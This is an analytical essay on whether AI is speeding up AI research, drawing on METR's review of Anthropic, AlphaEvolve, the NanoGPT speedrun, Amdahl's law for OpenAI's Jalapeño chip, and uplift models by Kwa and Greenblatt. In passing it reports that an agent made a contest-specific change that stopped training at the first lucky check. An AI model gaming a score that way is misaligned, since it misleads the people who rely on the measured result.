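Outsiders can't recalculate most of these numbers because the session logs, code and staff answers are private. They can check more when the companies work in public. Epoch AI, for example, could study the contributors to Codex because anyone can read its code. Other researchers could also repeat the training-code test with their own code, though their multiples would differ from Anthropic's unless they started from the same program.

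METR saw much more than the public can, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from METR's report. METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

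METR has little financial reason to flatter Anthropic. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. They add that METR may have overestimated the acceleration. The speedup may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster.

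The companies have reasons to report high numbers. Both sell coding agents, and reporting that a researcher uses $600 worth a day helps advertise them. When METR's report came out, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share sale ever, and investors might pay more for a company whose research is speeding up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration strengthens his case.

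Companies also have reasons to report lower numbers. A company that admits it has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy invites questions about why it is still going ahead. It may also want to hide from competitors how well its methods work. A company selling shares, however, has a reason to announce early that it has met a threshold, because investors in the United States can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk. This may help explain why Anthropic's prospectus went further than its system card.

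Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they will have access comparable to that of employees. They could then rate a sample of the tasks in the Automation Index themselves and see how often their ratings match Claude's.

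## Are training methods and models improving faster as a result?

If AI makes researchers more productive, training methods and models should be improving faster than they used to. Some of this is easy to measure by timing how long a program takes to train a model to a set standard. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement is due to AI, especially since companies keep their most valuable training methods secret.

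### How AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training

In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models and has sped up their training. It searches for better programs through a process like breeding.

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve instructions, a working program and an evaluator, which is code that tests and scores any version of the program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs. In each round, it picks some of the better ones, has a language model change them, and then compiles and tests the new versions. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores join the population for the next round. The system also preserves some variety, for example in the programs' length and complexity, because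 a search that always builds on the current best program can get stuck.

One of AlphaEvolve's first targets was a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way for the kernel to split the matrices into smaller pieces. *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* reports that this made multiplication 23% faster on average than with expert-designed rules, but reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%.

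The difference arises because the kernel takes up only a small part of the training run. Making it 1.23 times as fast cuts its running time by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23). If that shortens the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the run, which is also the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

A 1% cut in training time saves about 22 hours on a 90-day run. That is worth a lot of money when tens of thousands of chips are running, but it barely changes the date of the next model. Google would need 69 separate gains of 1% to halve the training time.

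AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to its computers, which freed 0.7% of the company's total computing resources. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system to improve the next generation of TPUs. Chief scientist Jeff Dean said that one of its circuit designs was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chip. The announcement doesn't give the circuit's effect on power, area or speed. It also reported that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a cache (a small, fast memory) should discard, work that had taken people months. This is a very large speed-up for the design task, but it doesn't measure how much faster the computers became.

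All these figures come from Google. The gains can be much larger when experts have worked less on a program, as in Anthropic's training-code task. Google DeepMind says the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models with AlphaEvolve.

### What agents have added to the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest to train a small language model quickly, shows how much faster people and agents can make a training program that experts have worked on for years. Contestants must use eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the model must predict text it hasn't seen to a fixed standard. They can change most other things about the program, and each new record builds on earlier ones.

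*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) counts 77 records in the contest between May 2024 and March 2026, as training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4, making it about 32 times as fast. One of the most important contributions was Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers during training, which cut the time by 21%. The contest's training runs are tiny compared with frontier training, but developers have since used Muon for much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

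The official history credits AI systems with four of the 77 records, and by August 2026 that count had risen to five. One agent replaced slow loops with faster library calls, which saved about 1.2%. Another combined two GPU operations so that the program no longer had to store the intermediate result, which saved about 0.9%. A third found that the program was silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

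Cunningham and Shetty call the agents' improvements shallow compared with Muon. That seems fair, but most recent human records are small too. No human record since early 2025 has saved more than 8%, and many human contestants also tune settings or borrow techniques. A person shared the credit for each of the first four AI records, and it isn't clear how much that person guided the agent or how many attempts failed. The sample is too small to show that agents' ideas are worse than a typical contestant's.

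### Why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain

Cunningham and Shetty of METR explain how agents can keep finding real improvements without speeding up a whole field much. They compare an algorithm to an apple tree whose apples are possible improvements. People can reach every apple, though it may take them a long time. Agents pick quickly and cheaply but can only reach apples up to a certain height.

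If λ is the share of apples within an agent's reach, the share left on the tree is:

λe<sup>−r<sub>H</sub>x<sub>H</sub> − r<sub>A</sub>x<sub>A</sub></sup> + (1 − λ)e<sup>−r<sub>H</sub>x<sub>H</sub></sup>

Here x<sub>H</sub> and x<sub>A</sub> are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r<sub>H</sub> and r<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

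Suppose there are 100 possible improvements to a training method, and an AI agent is capable of finding 40 of them. A first run finds 90% of those, or 36. A second run costs the same but finds only three or four more. Spending more on this agent won't find the other 60, so the laboratory should go back to paying people to look for them. When a better model comes out, it can find some of the improvements the first agent couldn't, and the cycle starts again.

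Most models of AI progress assume that better AI makes research permanently faster. In the apple-picking model, each new AI model instead produces a one-time jump in progress, after which people keep making progress at their old proportional rate. The jumps may be hard to see because companies release new models so often that one jump runs into the next.

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent try roughly 700 changes to a small training program over about two days. It found about 20 that worked, which together reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had missed them himself, but they were mostly adjustments to settings.

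Cunningham and Shetty's estimate of what an agent can add before it gets stuck is very rough. They put it at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another. Their model also leaves out researchers working with agents, which is how most researchers use AI. And it treats the tree as fixed, although a new idea like Muon can create many small improvements that agents can then find.

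### When do people become better value than agents?

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget beyond which people are better value than an AI agent. To calculate it for the NanoGPT contest in July 2026, METR estimated what the agent's gain would have cost in human work. The two contributors it interviewed had spent about 140 hours on six records that saved 9.8% in total. From this and an AI model's estimates for other records, METR used a round figure of $2,500 for each 1% saved.

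Each agent started with the contest's 78th record-setting program, which trained the model in about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to about $10,000 on model fees and GPU time. Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At the rate METR estimates for people, they would have made it about 4% faster for $10,000. Claude was better value than people only for the first $3,300 of spending, and GPT-5.5 only for the first $2,300.

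The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. Training times vary slightly from run to run, even when the program is the same, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest may pick one that was just lucky. To avoid this, METR ran each apparent improvement more than 40 times.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the two newer models' work and thought about 70% of their ideas were good enough to accept. Those ideas accounted for 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. The maintainer especially liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but would have rejected other changes because they only worked for this contest. For instance, Opus 4.8 stopped training at the first check that happened to reach the target.

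The horizons depend heavily on how much a human improvement costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The middle row could be too low, because METR didn't count all the time contributors spent thinking about ideas, or the research papers they borrowed from. One contributor estimated that he had spent about 500 hours over a year on general thinking and discussion. METR also warns that an agent will look worse if other agents have already made the easy improvements, and could look better than it is if its developer trained it on this contest.

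The method works only for problems with a clear score and fairly regular progress, and it measures agents working alone. Still, METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest, so an agent that is worth using for $3,000 hasn't changed the contest much.

### Have other public records sped up?

In August 2026, METR tested whether progress had sped up since January 2026 in seven long-running records of how well people can optimise something.

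| Record | What contestants or developers try to improve | Recent progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Regular gains since September 2025 | Five records |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier | Latest accepted record cut the time by about 23% | The latest record |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a Wikipedia file | No new record since October 2023 | None |
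| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial program for planning problems | 0.6% in the 2025 release, after 13.1% in 2024 | None |
| MIPLIB | Best known answers to a library of similar problems | Active, but not rising | None stated |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year on average | One small speed improvement |
| Matrix multiplication | The theoretical limit on how few operations are needed | A tiny improvement in 2024 | None |

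None of the seven showed a clear acceleration. By contrast, people are finding security flaws in software much faster. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, reported nine in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. The count for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, rose from six in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. AI was credited with finding 15 of cURL's 36 flaws and at least 18 of OpenSSL's 39.

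METR found this difference puzzling, because in January 2026 researchers had used AI to set new records on all five optimisation problems they tried, at little cost. One possible reason is that AI companies and software makers have spent heavily on finding security flaws. Another is that some problems suit language models better. A third is that agents that have found the easy flaws in one program can move on to millions of others, while everyone in the NanoGPT contest is working on the same short program.

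The seven records are also a limited guide to AI research. Only NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 involve training neural networks. Gurobi comes out once a year, so the effect of AI in 2026 could not have appeared yet. Contestants also don't always say when they used AI, and AI use could have contributed to NanoGPT's faster progress since September 2025.

### How much could the laboratories be hiding?

The most important explanation may be that AI companies are making faster progress but not publishing it. They have good reason not to, because a method that makes training 10% cheaper is worth far more to them than a contest record. They also announce some gains without fully explaining them. For example, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped make text generation more than 15% more efficient.

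The clearest evidence of secrecy is McCandlish's reason for the cuts to METR's report. According to Chan and Huamani, he didn't want Anthropic to share "exactly what is driving the speedup". So outsiders can't see some relevant methods or measurements. Anthropic also limits the help its public Fable 5 model gives with building frontier models, so its own researchers may get more from AI than NanoGPT contestants can.

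Secrecy can't fully explain the slow progress in public contests, because contestants have every reason to publish a record and can use most of the same public models as everyone else. If agents built on those models were very good at improving training methods, the contests should have sped up by now. They haven't, which is evidence that public agents can't yet do this kind of work well by themselves. It is much weaker evidence about what researchers inside the companies achieve with better models, more chips and years of experience.

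### What happens when there is no score to improve?

On NanoGPT, an agent tries to lower a given number, but researchers often have to decide what to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two questions of this kind. The questions came from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

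One question was how to control the personality a language model adopts, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for GPUs, and internet access.

The agents handled almost all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most of the technical problems they met, including repeated crashes on four rented machines. People had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

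The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the two papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

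Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting their papers in about 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have changed the experiments. AI might therefore be better at judging research than doing it, but this test can't show that, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have given the same verdicts.

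Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw almost all the same problems. However, they studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The models are also no longer the newest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models were improving rapidly on METR's tests related to AI research, and that this improvement was increasingly difficult to measure.

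Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unclear how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a lot without being able to write a good paper. Agents may not need to work alone either. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people.

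### Are the models improving faster?

Comparing the models themselves avoids some of these problems, because any secret method that works should eventually produce a better model. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen faster since about April 2024 than before.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares this index and three other measures with a single straight trend since 2023. Three of the four show strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit uses separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and have improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several other curves fit almost as well, so Epoch AI can't give a precise rate.

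Coding agents can't have started this acceleration, because hardly anyone was using them in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic previewed Claude Code. Reasoning models are a more likely cause. AI tools may have helped researchers develop those models, but the index doesn't measure this.

Whether progress sped up again in 2026 is less clear. thezvi notes that public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before. The evidence for a second acceleration is stronger when it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure was 1.9, which Infobae says was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

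This seems to be a second acceleration, because METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, when the faster trend that Epoch AI found had already begun. But Infobae reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure of this number. If so, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR's low and high figures for the acceleration would give about 1.2 and 2.6 times. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster period began. To separate AI's help from new methods that people would have found anyway, METR relied on judgement and, in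 part, on evidence it can't publish.

Faster improvement in models wouldn't by itself show that AI was speeding up research. Researchers might have discovered reasoning models at the same time without AI, or AI might have brought the discovery forward by months. Steady improvement wouldn't rule out a contribution from AI, because research may get harder as people use up the easier ideas. Suppose a laboratory's models used to improve by 10 points a year, and without AI the pace would now have fallen to 7. If AI makes research about 1.4 times as fast, the models will still improve by about 10 points a year.

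## How much does a faster step shorten the whole cycle?

Anthropic's contributors merge 8 times as much code as they used to, yet METR found that the company's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast. A gap like this is normal when AI speeds up some steps of a long process much more than others. The usual way to calculate the effect is Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program that can only partly run in parallel, and the same reasoning applies to any process with several steps:

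S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that one step took, s is how many times as fast that step has become, and S is how many times as fast the whole process has become. If a step took half the original time and becomes 10 times as fast, the process becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the step took no time, the process would only be twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

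### Jalapeño from first hires to deployment

OpenAI began hiring for Jalapeño in mid-2024 and planned to start deploying the chip by the end of 2026, about 30 months later. The engineers started writing RTL roughly seven months in. Design, from RTL to tape-out, took nine months, which leaves 14 for manufacturing, testing and preparing for deployment.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says designing such a chip normally used to take 18 to 24 months. If the design stage had taken that long, the whole project would have taken 39 to 45 months. The design stage was therefore 2 to 2.7 times as fast as usual, but the whole project was only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same result. Design takes up 46% of the 39-month project, so doubling its speed makes the whole project 1/(0.54 + 0.23), or 1.3, times as fast.

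If AI eliminated the nine months, the project would still take 21 months. That would be 1.9 to 2.1 times as fast as the 39 to 45 months, but only 1.4 times as fast as OpenAI's existing 30-month schedule. AI could save almost as much time, about seven months, by halving both the seven months before the RTL and the roughly seven months between the first chips' return from the factory and their deployment. In August, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production, improving its software and testing it with more models. AI can help with the software, but it can't do much to shorten a test that has to run for weeks.

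These results depend on where the project begins and ends. An established chip company wouldn't have to recruit a team first, so it might count from the architecture concept in late 2024. A company that needs chips in large numbers might count until the end of 2027, when Shan and colleagues expect most of the output.

| Period counted | Length (months) | Length with an 18–24 month design stage | Speed-up of the whole | Speed-up if the design stage took no time |
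|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture concept to first deployment | 26 | 35–41 | 1.3–1.6 | 2.1–2.4 |
| First hires to first deployment | 30 | 39–45 | 1.3–1.5 | 1.9–2.1 |
| First hires to large-scale output | 42 | 51–57 | 1.2–1.4 | 1.5–1.7 |

The calculation also assumes that Ho's 18 to 24 months start with the RTL. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes a multi-year cadence as normal for custom AI chips, and that cadence seems to include architecture work. If Ho's range does too, the comparable figure for Jalapeño is 12 months, so OpenAI saved 6 to 12 months and the project was 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as usual.

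So far, the whole saving of 9 to 15 months has been attributed to AI, but Broadcom, a strong team and a cautious design also contributed. If AI was responsible for half of that saving, it made the project only 1.15 to 1.25 times as fast.

Amdahl's law describes how long one chip takes, not how often new chips appear. In August, before it had deployed any Jalapeño chips, OpenAI said that a second generation was deep in development and a third was taking shape. If the company can't start a new chip until its design engineers are free, halving the design stage could let it release chips twice as often, though each chip would still take two-thirds to three-quarters as long as before.

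The same arithmetic applies within the design stage. When Cui and colleagues had a model add instructions to the BOOM processor, simulation and test generation together used at least three-quarters of the machine time. Even if everything else, including writing the RTL, had been instantaneous, machine time would have fallen by at most a quarter. That limit doesn't apply to calendar time, because the model ran on one machine while the simulations ran on many, in a shared cluster with 1,024 processor cores. But adding machines doesn't speed up every check. One simulator that chip researchers use took days to simulate a four-core processor running a billion instructions, and an agent that needs the result has to wait for it.

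### What does 8 times as much code mean for research?

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. Researchers can change the mix. If code becomes cheap, they might test five versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which one to test. In July 2026, Kwa used a model that allows for this to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic from the eightfold increase in code:

Y = C<sup>β</sup> × N<sup>1−β</sup>

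Y is the value of a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, and N is the amount of everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing results. β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumes that AI helps only with code, so N stays the same. If C grows by a factor of 8, Y grows by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8.

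Kwa has substantial doubts about β, and the uplift depends heavily on it. The uplift would be exactly 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4 if they spent two-thirds.

This version of the model, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. Kwa also worked out the general case, in which the elasticity, σ, can take other values and researchers divide their time in the most productive way:

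U = [βg<sup>σ−1</sup> + (1 − β)]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>

M = g<sup>σ</sup> / U<sup>σ−1</sup>

U is researcher uplift, g is how much more code a researcher produces per hour of coding, and M, the growth in total code output, is 8. When σ is zero, the formula for U becomes Amdahl's law, with β as the share of time and g as the speed-up. Kwa solved the two equations for a range of elasticities.

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
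|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel out. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster spend less time on it and more on the work that is holding them up. To produce 8 times as much code in that reduced time, they need a much larger coding speed-up, 23 times when σ is 0.5. When code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a speed-up of less than 5 times is enough.

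This robustness is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of the elasticity on uplift is approximately:

Δ ln U ≈ β(1 − β)[(ln M)²/2 − ln M](σ − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when M is e² (about 7.4) and only 0.08 when M is 8, but it grows quickly after that. If Anthropic's code output rose to 20 times its old level, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2, so the uplift would depend heavily on the elasticity.

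The amount of code people produce is also more informative than the speed at which they write it, because it reflects how much time they choose to spend coding, which gives some indication of how useful they find the extra code. If Anthropic had instead reported that its researchers wrote 8 times as much code per hour, the uplift could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.5 over the same range of elasticities.

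The eightfold increase also rules out strict complements (σ = 0), where code is useful only in a fixed proportion to other work. In that case, researchers who could write code instantly would have twice as much time for everything else, so they could use at most twice as much code. Kwa thinks an elasticity of 0.3 is also implausible, because it would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time coding. He puts the minimum at about 0.5. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its researchers divide their time.

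Demirer and colleagues found a much lower elasticity, 0.25, in their study of GitHub, but they were measuring how well AI's output substitutes for the human work that turns code into a release. Even so, Kwa's minimum also depends on researchers writing only code they have a use for. If much of Anthropic's extra code has little value, code will look like a better substitute for other work than it is.

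### Could the uplift be much lower than 2.8?

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code that an important result depends on. Kwa modeled this by assuming that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of that for low-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, they would now write low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, and the uplift would be 2.49. It would range from 2.33 to 2.66 if low-stakes code had made up between 90% and 30% of the original coding time.

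AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa takes a factor of 1.83 for this from METR's first trial and calls it a "sketchy central estimate". Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code. Adjusting for both this and the difference between low- and high-stakes code reduces the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Some of the new code does something new that hardly matters. At METR, people have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa doesn't calculate an adjusted range for this, but he suggests a way to set a minimum on the code's value. An hour that someone chooses to spend on such a project should be worth at least as much as an hour of writing important code by hand. If AI makes the person 25 times as fast, the code should then be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as important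 code that takes equally long to write by hand.

That reasoning fails if people don't choose well. Kwa's equations assume that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, but they may use AI because it is fun, convenient or company policy. He gives no adjusted range for this objection either, and expects the problem to get worse as AI becomes more useful. Developers in METR's first trial couldn't tell that AI was slowing them down, so probably not everyone at Anthropic knows exactly when to stop using it.

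Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 and thinks it is probably above 2 even after these objections. The uplift could also be higher than the 2.8 his simple model gives, because the model assumes AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the result would be 3.2.

Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single number. Rush says that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's real code output has grown by a factor closer to 2.5. With β at 0.5, that gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush is also less sure than Kwa about which employees the figure covers. They disagree mostly about how useful the code is, which Anthropic could help settle by having people or models examine a sample.

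### From researcher uplift to the pace of research

Researchers also need chips for their experiments, so doubling their output doesn't double the pace of research. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay published by his AI safety organisation:

R = L<sup>0.55</sup> × E<sup>0.45</sup>

R is the R&D speed-up, L is researcher uplift, and E is the growth in experiment compute. If L and E both double, research goes twice as fast. Holding E at 1 isolates the effect of AI's help. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 doubles its pace.

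The exponents are judgements, and Greenblatt considers a wide range at least somewhat plausible. If labour's exponent is 0.7, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.1 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of 2.7. If the exponent is 0.3, the same 2.83 uplift makes research 1.4 times as fast, and doubling its speed requires an uplift of about 10.

This formula is also Cobb-Douglas, but the elasticity matters much more here than it did for code, because researchers can spend the time they save on coding on planning but can't turn it into chips. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.55 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require an uplift of 11. At that elasticity, even unlimited labour couldn't make research more than 2.2 times as fast. Greenblatt thinks Cobb-Douglas is closer to the truth, at least while labour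 and computing power each grow less than about 30 times.

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. AI's help to researchers speeds up only the algorithms, so making R&D 1.77 times as fast makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast (⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓). Doubling the pace of overall progress requires an uplift of 5.3, compared with 3.5 for doubling the pace of R&D alone. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall progress, so 5.3 seems to be the better comparison.

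Other estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress are higher. Greenblatt believes the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Anthropic said in the Mythos Preview system card that a doubling would take roughly 10 times the uplift it was seeing, which would be 40 if it meant the median of 4 that its staff reported. Greenblatt doubts that so much is necessary. By his own formula, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than 5 times as fast, although he doesn't trust the formula at uplifts that high.

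A faster pace of research shortens only the research part of a model's development. The hypothetical laboratory needed 20 months for a new model, 12 of them for research. At 1.77 times the old pace, it finishes the research in just under seven months and releases the model after about 15. Having 8 times as much code therefore makes the whole development cycle about 1.35 times as fast. This assumes that the laboratory settles for the same amount of improvement as before, instead of using the five months it saved to make the model better.

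### Which figures really disagree?

As another measure of how much its researchers value their agents, OpenAI asked them what they would give up to avoid losing the agents for three months. In the results, published in an autumn update to its September report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

If 60% of a team with agents does as well as the whole team without them, each person with agents is worth 1/0.6, or about 1.7, people without them. Kwa and Greenblatt instead define uplift as how much faster everyone would have to work to do as well without AI. Extra people help less than extra speed, partly because they have to coordinate with each other, so the equivalent uplift is probably below 1.7. The answer about computing power implies a similar figure, about 1.3 with Greenblatt's exponents. Both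 conversions are rough, since people may have other reasons to protect their colleagues or their chips.

The table sorts the main figures by what they measure.

| What the figure measures | Figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on set tasks, timed | 0.84 times | METR's first trial, early 2025 |
| Speed on current tasks, self-reported | 3 times (median) | METR's survey, early 2026 |
| Speed of the chip design stage | 2–2.7 times | Jalapeño compared with Ho's baseline |
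| Speed of the whole chip project | 1.3–1.5 times | Jalapeño, first hires to planned deployment |
| Code merged per contributor | 8 times | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of R&D led by AI | 26% | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Researcher uplift, informed guess | 1.55 times | Greenblatt at Redwood Research, for Mythos Preview |
| Researcher uplift, from what people would trade | About 1.3–1.7 times | Calculated from OpenAI's survey, autumn 2026 |
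| Researcher uplift, from code output | About 2.5 times | Kwa, July 2026 |
| Researcher uplift, self-reported | 4 times (median) | Anthropic's staff, March 2026 |
| Researcher uplift, self-reported | 12 times (average) | Anthropic's staff, autumn 2026, in The Indian Express |
| Pace of overall progress, AI's effect | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic, September 2026, according to thezvi |
| Pace of benchmark progress, all causes | 1.9 times | METR, October 2026 |

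Some of the figures that look furthest apart are compatible, such as Anthropic's 8 and its "at least 1.5". Kwa's simple model converts 8 times as much code into an uplift of 2.8, and Greenblatt's formula converts that uplift into overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. This agreement doesn't prove that either model is right. The 26% is a share of the work, not a speed, so it can't be converted into any of the other figures.

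Greenblatt's estimate of researcher uplift, 1.55, conflicts with the staff's estimate of 4, since both are about Mythos Preview and both are meant to cover a person's whole output. Under his formula, an uplift of 1.55 would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, while an uplift of 4 would make it 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question carefully would give an answer closer to his. He suggests surveying people who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means, even if that makes the sample less representative.

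METR's later findings, though very uncertain, suggest that Greenblatt may have been too cautious. According to thezvi, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimates imply that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its old level by October. In Greenblatt's formula, that corresponds to an uplift of about 3.7, though with newer models than Mythos Preview.

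The staff's estimate of 12 looks too high by the same test. It would make overall progress about 3 times as fast, which is at the very top of METR's range, and that range includes acceleration that had other causes. According to Infobae, METR called the staff's answers very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

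## Who or what decides when the next large training run starts?

Finishing research early brings a training run forward only if the developer also has the chips, buildings and money, and its leaders decide to go ahead. Different people control each of these. In 2026, leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic held back training for safety reasons, which changed their schedules by weeks even though the supply of chips stayed the same.

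### Chips, memory and data centres

Axios reports that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others for its next frontier run because Jalapeño doesn't train models. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer lists ten companies that provide it with chips, cloud computing, data centres or energy (Friar, 2026). She adds that frontier training and serving large numbers of users place different demands on chips, networks and power. Having many suppliers gives OpenAI some choice, but spare inference chips may not help with a training run.

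Nvidia strongly influences when new training chips arrive. The first systems with its Rubin chip started reaching customers in August 2026. A developer that wants to train on Rubin has to plan around that date, or start on older chips and add Rubin chips as they arrive.

Nvidia and Broadcom depend in turn on TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that manufactures their chips. TSMC controls when a new manufacturing process is ready and how many wafers each customer gets. Even if engineers finish a design faster, the wafers still spend three to four months in the factory before packaging.

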